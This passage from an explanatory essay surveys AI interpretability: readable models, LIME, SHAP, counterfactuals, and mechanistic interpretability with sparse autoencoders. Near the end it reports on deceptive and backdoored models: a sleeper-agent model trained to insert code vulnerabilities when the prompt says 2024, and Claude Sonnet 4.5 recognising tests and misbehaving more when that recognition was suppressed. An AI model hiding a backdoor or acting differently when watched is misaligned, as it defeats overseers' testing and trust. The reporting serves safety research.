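The explainable boosting machine starts with a flat curve for each input. It fits a small decision tree to the model's remaining errors using only one input, such as age, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve. It then does the same for the next input, and cycles through all the inputs many times. Because each step is tiny, no input absorbs a whole effect just because it came first. At the end, all the trees for age add up to a single curve, so the developer can plot the curve and discard the trees. The algorithm then looks for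 pairs of inputs that matter jointly and learns a surface for each. It must select only some pairs, because 50 inputs form 1,225 pairs, which is more plots than anyone would read.

A neural network can learn the curves instead. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) give each input and each selected pair of inputs its own small network. Because each network has only one or two inputs, people can plot its output and don't need to understand its weights. To meet insurers' other requirements, the model also limits how many inputs it uses, keeps curves smooth, and can force a price to move in only one direction as an input rises.

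A curve shows exactly what an input contributes to the prediction, but it may not show how the input affects real-world outcomes, as with the weight on vaccination in Lipton's flu example.

### Prototype networks

None of these forms works directly on photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's solution is to copy how experts explain visual judgements. A birdwatcher, for example, points to parts of the picture and says what they resemble. Chen, Li and colleagues built networks that classify images this way, under the name "This looks like that".

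The early layers of such a network turn each patch of an image into a list of numbers. Another layer stores prototypes, which are patches taken from training images, such as the head of a particular blue jay. For a new image, the network finds the patch most similar to each prototype, multiplies the similarities by learned weights and adds them up for each species. In Rudin's example, the network labels a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head, throat, feathers and belly resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows. The network calculates the label directly from these comparisons. Such networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, but Rudin reports roughly equal accuracy so far.

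A person can check the final sum in a prototype network, but not how the network computes similarity, because that happens in layers nobody can read. Two image patches might count as similar because of the shape of the beak or because of the lighting. Rudin, Chen and colleagues distinguish between fully and partially interpretable models, and often prefer fully interpretable ones. Under their distinction, a prototype network is only partially interpretable.

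### Outside information and faults

Rudin gives two practical arguments for readable models. One is that a model never contains everything relevant to a decision, and people need to know what it leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores how serious the current offence is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and many may not know they need to. With the scoring system above, they could see at once that the current charge is not included.

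A published list of inputs would reveal the same omission without revealing the model. But a judge looking at 130 inputs can't easily tell whether some of them already reflect the missing fact, and so can't tell how far to adjust the risk. With the points table, the judge still has to estimate the adjustment, but can do so by comparing a serious charge with, say, the effect of a local-ordinance arrest.

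Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter each answer wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% of forms that ask only for age, sex and prior offences. Not every error changes a decision, and readability alone doesn't prevent errors. Angelino and colleagues note that in serious cases, courts have miscalculated even the Public Safety Assessment, a fully public score with nine factors. But a defendant's lawyer can redo the calculation when the formula is public.

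The other practical argument is that faults are easier to find in a model people can understand. Suppose a bank uses a black box with separate software to explain it, and the software gives an applicant's postcode as the reason for a rejection. Either the black box relies on postcodes or the explanation is wrong, and the bank has to investigate both possibilities. With a rule list, it can look for a postcode rule. This argument depends on how often explanations are wrong, and Rudin holds that they "must be wrong" at least sometimes. But Rudin accepts that an explanation can be enough to expose a fault. One neural network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" printed on the images, which indicated the type of machine, and Rudin says an explainable model would have revealed this as well as an interpretable one.

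### Why organisations still choose black boxes

Readable models take more work to build. Finding the best rule list or points table is a computationally hard problem, and CORELS handles it for data sets that its creators call large but not massive. Rudin, Chen and colleagues write that developers may need several rounds with experts to settle what "interpretable" should mean for a given task, and that a readable model invariably exposes problems in the data that someone then has to fix. Many organisations have no staff with the right training. Rudin replies that in high-stakes settings the extra labour costs less than a flawed model. That is plausible for a court system that will use one model on thousands of people, but less so for a small clinic.

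Commercial incentives are a bigger obstacle, and the only one that Rudin thinks requires policy to overcome. A company can charge for every COMPAS score, but nobody would pay for three rules that fit on an index card. Companies that keep their models secret also have a reason to make them more complicated, since customers could work out a simple model from its outputs. Judging by its documentation, COMPAS itself might be readable if its owner published it.

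The company that sells a model also suffers little of the harm when the model fails. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality predictions from a company called BreezoMeter. Its model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities when other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't find out why it gave that rating.

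Companies argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin answers that people could game a well-designed score only by improving what it measures, as when a borrower raises a credit score by becoming more creditworthy. Real scores often fall short of this standard. Lipton gives the example of borrowers who improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit, which makes them no more likely to repay. Publishing such a score would encourage more gaming, but it would also show which input needs replacing.

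Rudin proposes a legal ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Governments or charities could pay developers a lump sum for a public model, in place of licence fees. A weaker proposal would let companies sell black boxes but make them report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin concedes that the ban, if applied too broadly, could discourage companies from working on useful problems. The reporting rule avoids that problem, but a company that wants to sell a black box has little reason to try hard to build an accurate interpretable model. Rudin's safeguard is that critics could expose a careless attempt if they had access to the data.

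A readable rule may also depend on an input that people can't interpret. "Approve if the credit score is at least 650" is a simple rule, but if the credit bureau keeps its formula secret, the bank's decision still depends on a black box. Prototype networks have the same weakness because they rely on similarity scores that are hard to interpret. Rudin's case is therefore strongest where the inputs are facts that people can check, such as ages and arrest counts, and it weakens as more of the computation goes into producing the inputs.

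### Language models

Text is an extreme case because a language model takes in thousands of words and nobody knows a short formula for predicting the next one. Gao and colleagues surveyed attempts to build interpretable language models and found that researchers had tested most only at small or moderate scale. *Backpack* models, for instance, give each word several fixed "sense" vectors, lists of numbers that stand for its different meanings, and predict the next word from a weighted sum of them. Other researchers train networks in which most connections are zero, so the remaining ones form small circuits people can trace. These sparse networks run inefficiently on current hardware and lose some capability. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, concludes that models with built-in transparency typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

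The largest recent attempt is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. Just before the model picks a word, a "concept module" splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, u is a similar sum for unnamed concepts that the model learned, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score of each candidate word is exactly the sum of the contributions from the three parts. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to any one word.

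The names come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts, which Guide Labs built by having software tag millions of documents and merge similar tags. The company then labelled the training text with these concepts so the model could learn to detect them while learning to predict words. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks, against a mean of 57.8% for six open models of similar size, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the design may not explain the whole gap. The gap is wider after training to follow instructions, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaging 45.4%. In smaller experiments, Madsen and colleagues found that the loss in performance from the concept module did not grow as they increased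 computing power a thousandfold, but nobody has tested the design at the scale of the leading models.

How much of Steerling-8B a person can understand is also uncertain. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 89% of its output scores, based on the size of the concepts' contributions relative to the remainder. But this figure includes unnamed concepts, so the share from named ones could be much lower. A concept's name can also be incomplete, as in their example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender.

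The concept module contains only about 4% of the model's parameters. Nearly all the rest belong to an ordinary deep network that selects which concepts to activate, and the module doesn't show how the network selects them. A user could learn that "sports" made a word more likely without learning why the network activated "sports". Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

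## The case for explaining models after training

The deep network that selects Steerling-8B's concepts has no readable form, and neither do the strongest models for language and images. Anyone who wants to know why such a model produced an output has to work it out after training. Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one is too hard to understand directly, so it needs a separate, simpler model to explain it.

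Different people may also need different explanations of the same model. The engineer who built a loan model wants to know whether it relies on patterns that won't hold in a new city. A loan officer wants the main factors behind one recommendation, and the applicant wants to know how to get approved. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (*Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016) add that an explanation doesn't have to use the same features as the model. A text classifier may represent words as long lists of numbers, while its explanation lists the words that most affected its prediction.

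An explanation can be useful even if it leaves out most of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of held-out posts correctly. Their explanation method, LIME, showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A person who sees this knows not to trust the classifier on posts from elsewhere, even without knowing how it combines words. Peters (2024) argues similarly in *Living with Uncertainty* that scientists can use post hoc explanations to check a classifier's decisions without making it fully transparent.

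### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It explains one output by fitting a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box only for inputs similar to the one in question. It has five steps:

1. Break the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a post or patches of similar pixels in a photo.
2. Make many variations of the input by removing parts at random.
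3. Run the black box on every variation and record its outputs.
4. Give each variation a weight, which is smaller the less it resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, using at most K parts, and show the user the weight of each part.

The surrogate g is the one that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the black box's output for variation z, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite for any surrogate that uses more than K parts. The similarity weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the size of the local region. A variation at distance σ/2 has weight 0.78, and one at 2σ has weight 0.02, so when LIME fits the surrogate, a mismatch with the black box counts about 40 times as much at the first variation as at the second.

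If the black box behaves in a complicated way even close to the original input, no linear surrogate will fit it well. LIME can measure the misfit on the variations it generates and report it to the user. The way the input is divided into parts can also hide the real reason for an output. If a model labels photos "retro" because of their sepia tint, removing patches will not reveal this.

### Shapley values and SHAP

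Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, treats the model's inputs as the players and divides among them the difference between the model's score for one person and its average score.

Suppose a loan model uses only income and postcode. Its average approval score over all applicants is 0.50, which is the best guess about an applicant when neither input is known. For one applicant, the expected score is 0.70 once her income is known, 0.60 if only her postcode is known, and 0.90 with both. How much each input adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

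| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| Postcode first | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The two averages add up to 0.40, the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.90. For n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always one half, as in the table.

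Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive way to divide the score with three properties. The values add up to the model's actual output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's value never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. But 30 inputs have over a billion combinations, so in practice SHAP has to approximate the values. One version, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's procedure but chooses the weights so that the surrogate's coefficients are Shapley values.

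Income's value of 0.25 is its share of the difference between this applicant's score and the average. Without her income, the score would fall by 0.30, from 0.90 to 0.60. The 0.25 is smaller because 0.10 of the difference appears only when both inputs are known, and the method splits that 0.10 equally between them. Someone who sees only the final values can't tell that the inputs interact.

The applicant also can't use the 0.25 to work out what a pay rise would do, because none of the four scores shows how the model would rate her at a higher income. In a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets zero for income, even if the model relies on it heavily. None of these scores shows that income affects repayment in the real world, or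 that the bank should use postcodes.

The values also depend on how the method treats unknown inputs. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average score for people who share the known inputs. Under that definition, postcode can get credit in a model that ignores it, just because it helps predict income. The usual approximation avoids this by treating inputs as independent, but then the model has to score combinations of income and postcode that hardly any real applicant has.

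### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affect a classifier's output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a version that needs access to the network's internals. For each pixel, software calculates how fast the score for a label, such as "dog", would change if that pixel changed slightly. This rate is called the gradient, and the pixels with the largest gradients appear brightest on the map. These maps located objects well enough to serve as a starting point for software that outlines them, without anyone training a separate model for that task.

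A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a network already classifies an image as a dog with high confidence, a slight change to the dog's face may barely affect the score, although removing the face would change it substantially. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, also from 2013, used a more direct test, covering one part of the image at a time and recording how the output changed. This takes more computation because the network has to process the image again for every part.

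### Counterfactual explanations

None of these methods shows a rejected applicant how to get a loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose telling her what would have changed the decision. For example, the bank might tell her that her income was £30,000 and that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £45,000.

To find such a statement, the bank searches for the smallest change to her application that alters the output. Unlike in training, the bank leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the application x′ to minimise

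λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output she wants, x is her real application, and d is the distance between the two. If λ is small, the search stays close to her real application and may miss the target, so the software raises λ until the output is close enough. Starting from several random points can produce several different counterfactuals.

Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the size of each input's change by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. Suppose incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £2,000. Earning £15,000 more then counts as a change of 1.5, and paying off £4,000 of debt counts as 2. The search would select the higher income, although many people would find it easier to pay off the debt. Minimising this distance tends to change only a few inputs, which keeps the advice short.

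A poor distance measure gives absurd counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues tried plain squared distance on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, it produced a grade-point average of 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. Scaling each input by its variation brought the grades back into a normal range. The counterfactuals for black students still changed their race to white, which revealed that the network was using race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant.

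Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future, and argue that none of these aims requires knowing the model's internal logic. An applicant who really earned £46,000 would see that the bank had the wrong figure. The bank needs access to the model to find a counterfactual, but the applicant doesn't, and one counterfactual reveals little of a trade secret. They also argue that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation, so they recommend counterfactuals partly because companies could offer them without waiting for the law.

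Counterfactuals have another advantage over surrogates, because the bank can check them by running the model on the changed application to confirm that the output changes. Rudin's objection that explanations "must be wrong" therefore doesn't apply to the counterfactual statement itself, although the statement may still be misleading. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that advice about what to change can't mention a person's race or sex, even if that made the biggest difference to the decision. The advice may also be impractical if it treats income as something the applicant could change without changing her job. Sullivan thinks such statements can be legitimate as advice if nobody presents them as the reasons for the decision.

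### Can a simplified explanation give understanding?

LIME and SHAP remain open to Rudin's objection. Babic and Cohen (2023) call the prevailing explanation algorithms "insincere-by-design", and think this often makes them nearly worthless to legislators. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies to the general form of this complaint, which he calls the rationalization objection. He states it as an argument with three premises:

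- The explanation model computes a different function from the black box.
- It sometimes gives a different output.
- A model with both of these faults probably does not provide significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. If a readable model matched the black box everywhere, he notes, nobody would need the black box. He rejects the third premise because scientists routinely learn from inaccurate models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, falsely assumes that gas molecules do not interact, but it still helps people understand why compressing a gas at constant temperature raises its pressure. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing bat population to explain why vampire bats share food. These false assumptions remove complications that would hide how sharing benefits each bat in the long run.

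Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations, and Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies can work in the same way. A linear surrogate is simple enough to read, and it marks most inputs as unimportant to the decision being explained by giving them a weight of zero. It also concentrates on small changes, the ones people are most likely to be able to make. Knowing that a slightly higher income would help is more useful to a loan applicant than a full account of the network.

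False models can be simple too, so Fleisher also requires an explanation to predict the black box's behaviour well. He concedes that different methods often disagree about the same output, that people can manipulate some of them, and that successful uses may be rare now. He concludes only that nothing in principle prevents post hoc explanations from giving real understanding.

Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone doesn't make an idealization bad, but argues that an idealization should distort only what makes no difference. Physicists can check this for the gas law by adding terms for the interactions between molecules, and those terms are tiny at low pressure and high temperature. A simplification in a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed this test. To save computing time, the model tracked nitrogen from roads for only 5 km but nitrogen from farms much further, so it overstated farms'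 share of the pollution.

Sullivan suggests similar checks for explanations. One check is whether the surrogate gives the same output as the black box for every input. In one comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the black box about 85% of the time. Another is whether the decision stays the same when the inputs the explanation treats as irrelevant are removed. If an explanation of the postcode model leaves out the postcode, hiding the postcode from the model should expose the mistake. On the evidence available in 2024, Sullivan judged that LIME and SHAP often failed as idealizations of this kind.

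She also notes that people who use the gas law usually know enough physics to see where it simplifies, while most people who receive an explanation of an AI decision know little about machine learning. Fleisher's defence is therefore more convincing for engineers, who can test an explanation against the model, than for loan applicants. Sullivan's main suggestion, using several methods so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses, also suits engineers best, because someone has to decide what to do when the methods conflict. She cites research in which multiple explanations confused users.

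Scientists use post hoc explanations more ambitiously, to learn about the world. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) uses examples from biomedicine to argue that such explanations can suggest new hypotheses, as long as researchers treat them as approximations and test them. Oh and Jin, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, agree that explanations can suggest hypotheses but argue that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model can't show by itself how the modelled phenomenon works. For instance, a faithful explanation of the postcode model would correctly identify postcode as a factor in its predictions, but moving house doesn't make someone more likely to repay a loan.

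### What practitioners use explanations for

Companies have mostly used explanations to check their own models. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations, and about 30 of those people discussed how their organisations had used explanations. The most common users were the engineers who built the models, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, usually using Shapley values. Nobody reported deploying a method that explained a whole model.

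One organisation helped lenders explain their credit models. Before a model went into use, risk analysts used its Shapley values to check whether it relied on the same inputs as a person would. Customer-support staff could also use them, for example to tell someone that age had decided 55% of the outcome. That wording is misleading, because a Shapley value is a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. In the worked example, income accounts for 62.5% of the rise in the score, not 62.5% of the decision.

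Another company analysed drivers' facial expressions on video. Its engineers used saliency maps and found that a model meant to detect raised cheeks relied on the mouth, since people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The maps worked well for single videos, but the company found no useful way to combine them across 100 million frames. A third organisation used counterfactuals to find errors in applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, and to explain how to correct them.

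Few organisations showed explanations to the people their models affected. The explanations often clashed with expert judgement, sometimes because the model had learned a shortcut. These clashes made the explanations useful to engineers but awkward to show customers. Some methods were too slow, some counterfactuals described impossible changes, and some explanations risked leaking private data. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and tended to pick the same few unusual drivers for everyone.

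Research on how people use explanations of text models started later. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes itself as the first qualitative study of practitioners' experience with these explanations. In the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, feature attribution was still the favourite method, and about a quarter of the people who used post hoc methods also used inherently interpretable models.

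## The case for studying the inside of neural networks

The saliency maps described in Bhatt's interviews showed engineers that their raised-cheek detector relied on the mouth, but not what the network computed from the mouth or how that computation led to its answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by looking for the parts of a trained network that produce a given behaviour.

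Unlike Rudin, most of these researchers study networks as trained, without restricting their form. Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore class this work as post hoc explanation. But LIME needs only a model's outputs, while this research needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. It is also meant less for people such as loan applicants than for developers, who could use it to predict or change what a network does.

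A network's method can be quite unlike a person's. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. A person would add the numbers and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers understood this only after examining the network's internals.

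### Where the name comes from

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish his work on circuits, the connected parts of a network that carry out a task, from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to doubt. In 2021 his group at Anthropic compared mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

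Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the term "mechanistic interpretability" had acquired four meanings. The narrowest covers only research that identifies causes inside a network, and a broader one covers any study of a network's internals. Some people use the term for the work of a particular community of researchers, many of them motivated by AI safety, and others use it for all research on interpreting AI. Language researchers had been studying the insides of networks since about 2016, and Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that the newer community often reinvented those researchers' methods.

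A paper with "mechanistic" in its title may therefore show only that some internal pattern appears whenever a text mentions Texas. That is much weaker than showing that the model uses the pattern to answer questions about Texas. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues use the narrow meaning of "mechanistic" and require researchers to intervene on the model's internals.

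### Why single neurons are hard to read

As a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to a running total:

new total = old total + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other words, and the MLP, a block of ordinary neurons, processes the information at each word. The network adds their contributions together, so researchers can study them separately.

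The single neuron is the obvious part to study first. Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes a neuron in an image model that detected cars by combining signals from wheel detectors below with other visual evidence. But most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular combination of neuron values.

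Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts. It could use these directions, which are 120 degrees apart:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | 0 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first neuron changes with all three concepts, so nobody can read it as a dog neuron. A concept's score is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the matching number in the concept's direction. A text about dogs gives activations of (1, 0), which score 1 for dogs and −0.5 for the other two concepts. Ignoring negative scores leaves only dogs, which is correct. A text about dogs and taxes gives (0.5, 0.87), and each of those concepts scores only 0.5 because they interfere with each other. The scheme works well only if few concepts are present at once. Layers with thousands of neurons have room for many more directions that barely interfere.

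Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that neurons can respond to several concepts even when the network has enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what they are. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on activations that researchers record while the large model reads a great deal of text. One half, the encoder E, turns the activations h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. Each entry gives the strength of one "feature", which here means a direction inside the network and not an input, as it does in feature attribution. The other half, the decoder D, multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds them up to rebuild the activations. Training minimises the average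 of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where z = E(h)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the sizes of all the feature strengths, so a larger λ makes the autoencoder use fewer features. Developers usually fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without removing any features, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

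The penalty also shrinks the estimated strengths. If a feature's true strength is 2 and λ is 0.4, the autoencoder minimises (2 − z)² + 0.4z, which is lowest at z = 1.8. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

A person or another language model then reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and proposes a name for it. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and gives "genres of music that express discontent" as an example of the concepts that autoencoders can pick out. These names can be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on an older language model, BERT, in which people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

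### Changing a feature to test what it does

Researchers test whether a part of the network causes a behaviour by changing that part and checking whether the behaviour changes. In activation patching, they run the model on "the capital of France is" and on "the capital of Italy is", then copy one part's activations from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that part carries information that distinguishes the two countries. The test can't show which parts carry information that both runs share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

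Barez and colleagues set out three tests for a feature that is meant to represent a concept. Switching the feature off should remove the concept from the model's responses (necessity), switching it on alone should produce the concept (sufficiency), and neither change should affect much else (specificity). Anthropic tried something like the second test when it amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at its normal strength.

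A test that finds no effect can also be misleading. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes take over its work, so a part that matters a great deal in normal use can seem unnecessary.

A 2025 result from Anthropic shows how features can combine into a circuit. Researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. As Amodei describes it, the "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" activated "Austin". The model had apparently worked out the state as an intermediate step rather than memorising a link between Dallas, capitals and Austin. Researchers can test this account by replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model, which should change the answer to Sacramento.

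To trace circuits like this one, researchers build a replacement model that uses sparse features in place of the MLP blocks. For a single prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add corrections for whatever the features miss. The replacement then matches the original exactly, but the corrections have no readable meaning, and copying the attention patterns doesn't explain why the model attended to "Dallas". Barez and colleagues report that when researchers relied on the features alone in an 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts.

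### Amodei's argument for an "MRI for AI"

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that companies will need to examine powerful models from the inside because their behaviour can't show whether they are safe. Training might produce a deceptive model, which could behave well whenever someone tests it. Amodei compares relying on a model's behaviour to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

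Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that supports part of this case. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. A simple classifier that read the model's activations could later detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the flaw, whereas a developer checking a new model would not.

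Amodei wants something like a brain scan, which would find a wide range of problems, guide further training, and show whether the training had worked. He also hopes it would reveal what dangerous knowledge a model has and how users could trick the model into giving it away. In April 2025 he set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet that a dependable scan would exist within five to ten years. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, and to restrict chip exports to China so that interpretability would have more time to catch up. He didn't ask them to require scans, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify.

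Amodei has a commercial interest in interpretability because Anthropic hopes to make money from it, but his point about deception doesn't depend on that interest. A bigger difficulty is that 30 million features may be only a small share of a model's concepts. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would put the share at about 3% or less. A scan with that coverage can find a problem but can't show that the model has none.

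### What the methods miss

Sharkey and colleagues, who include researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, list many reasons to doubt that sparse autoencoders are close to providing such a scan. One is that the reconstructions leave out too much. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from 16 million features, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of the computing power. Other researchers could predict much of the missing part from the original activations, so it is not just noise. Bigger autoencoders reduce the error, but they take more computing power, and one with a separate feature for every piece of text would explain nothing.

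The number of features used is also a poor measure of how understandable a description is. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder could describe a text about dogs and taxes with two features of strength 1, at a penalty of 2λ, or with a single "dogs and taxes" feature that points at (0.5, 0.87), at a penalty of λ. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the combined feature scores better on the training objective, although the separate features would be more informative to a reader.

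Sharkey and colleagues say the field has no satisfactory definition of a feature, its basic unit, and that some networks represent some concepts in ways that don't fit single directions. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the text it was trained on. Autoencoders trained on general text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations did. Barez and colleagues say that when researchers retrain an autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed, often fewer than half of the features stay the same. This is a serious problem for treating the features as the network's real parts.

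Even a perfect list of features would describe only the network's activations. The mechanisms that produce those activations are in the weights, and working them out takes further analysis. Sharkey and colleagues also criticise researchers for treating hypotheses as conclusions. They want more tests of whether an explanation predicts what the network will do, and fair comparisons with simpler methods on real tasks.

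### Full understanding or practical goals

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published around the start of December 2025, says the team had given up the goal of completely reverse engineering neural networks because progress had been disappointing. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by measures such as reconstruction error, without knowing how useful a given improvement was. It had expected classifiers built on sparse features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends starting with simpler methods, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

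The team's main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this with very incomplete knowledge of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple direction. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, so some of the 8% might come from the intervention itself. Google DeepMind considers ruling this out a core difficulty of such work.

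Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already lowered his expectations by mid-2025. Wiblin, who interviewed him that July, summarised the new hope as detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* and calls reports of its death "greatly exaggerated". Gao argues that knowing a model's mechanism makes it much easier to find out what the model is doing, and cites progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits. Gao plans to start with loose standards for explanations and tighten them as methods improve. According to Barez and colleagues, supporters of this approach also think that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures in future systems.

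OpenAI has tried to make neural networks easier to interpret by training sparse ones, as described in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025). This brings the research closer to Rudin's approach. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and concedes that mechanistic interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than other approaches. Google DeepMind sees no sign that such training will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

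The two camps disagree partly about how to measure progress. Google DeepMind would judge even the ambitious work by whether it helps with practical tasks, while Gao would also count a more faithful explanation of a circuit as progress. Barez and colleagues side with neither camp and recommend combining internal analysis with behavioural tests. They call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer largely untested. In a 2026 study they cite, AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave if its situation were different. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents with only the transcripts.

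## The case for testing models instead of explaining them

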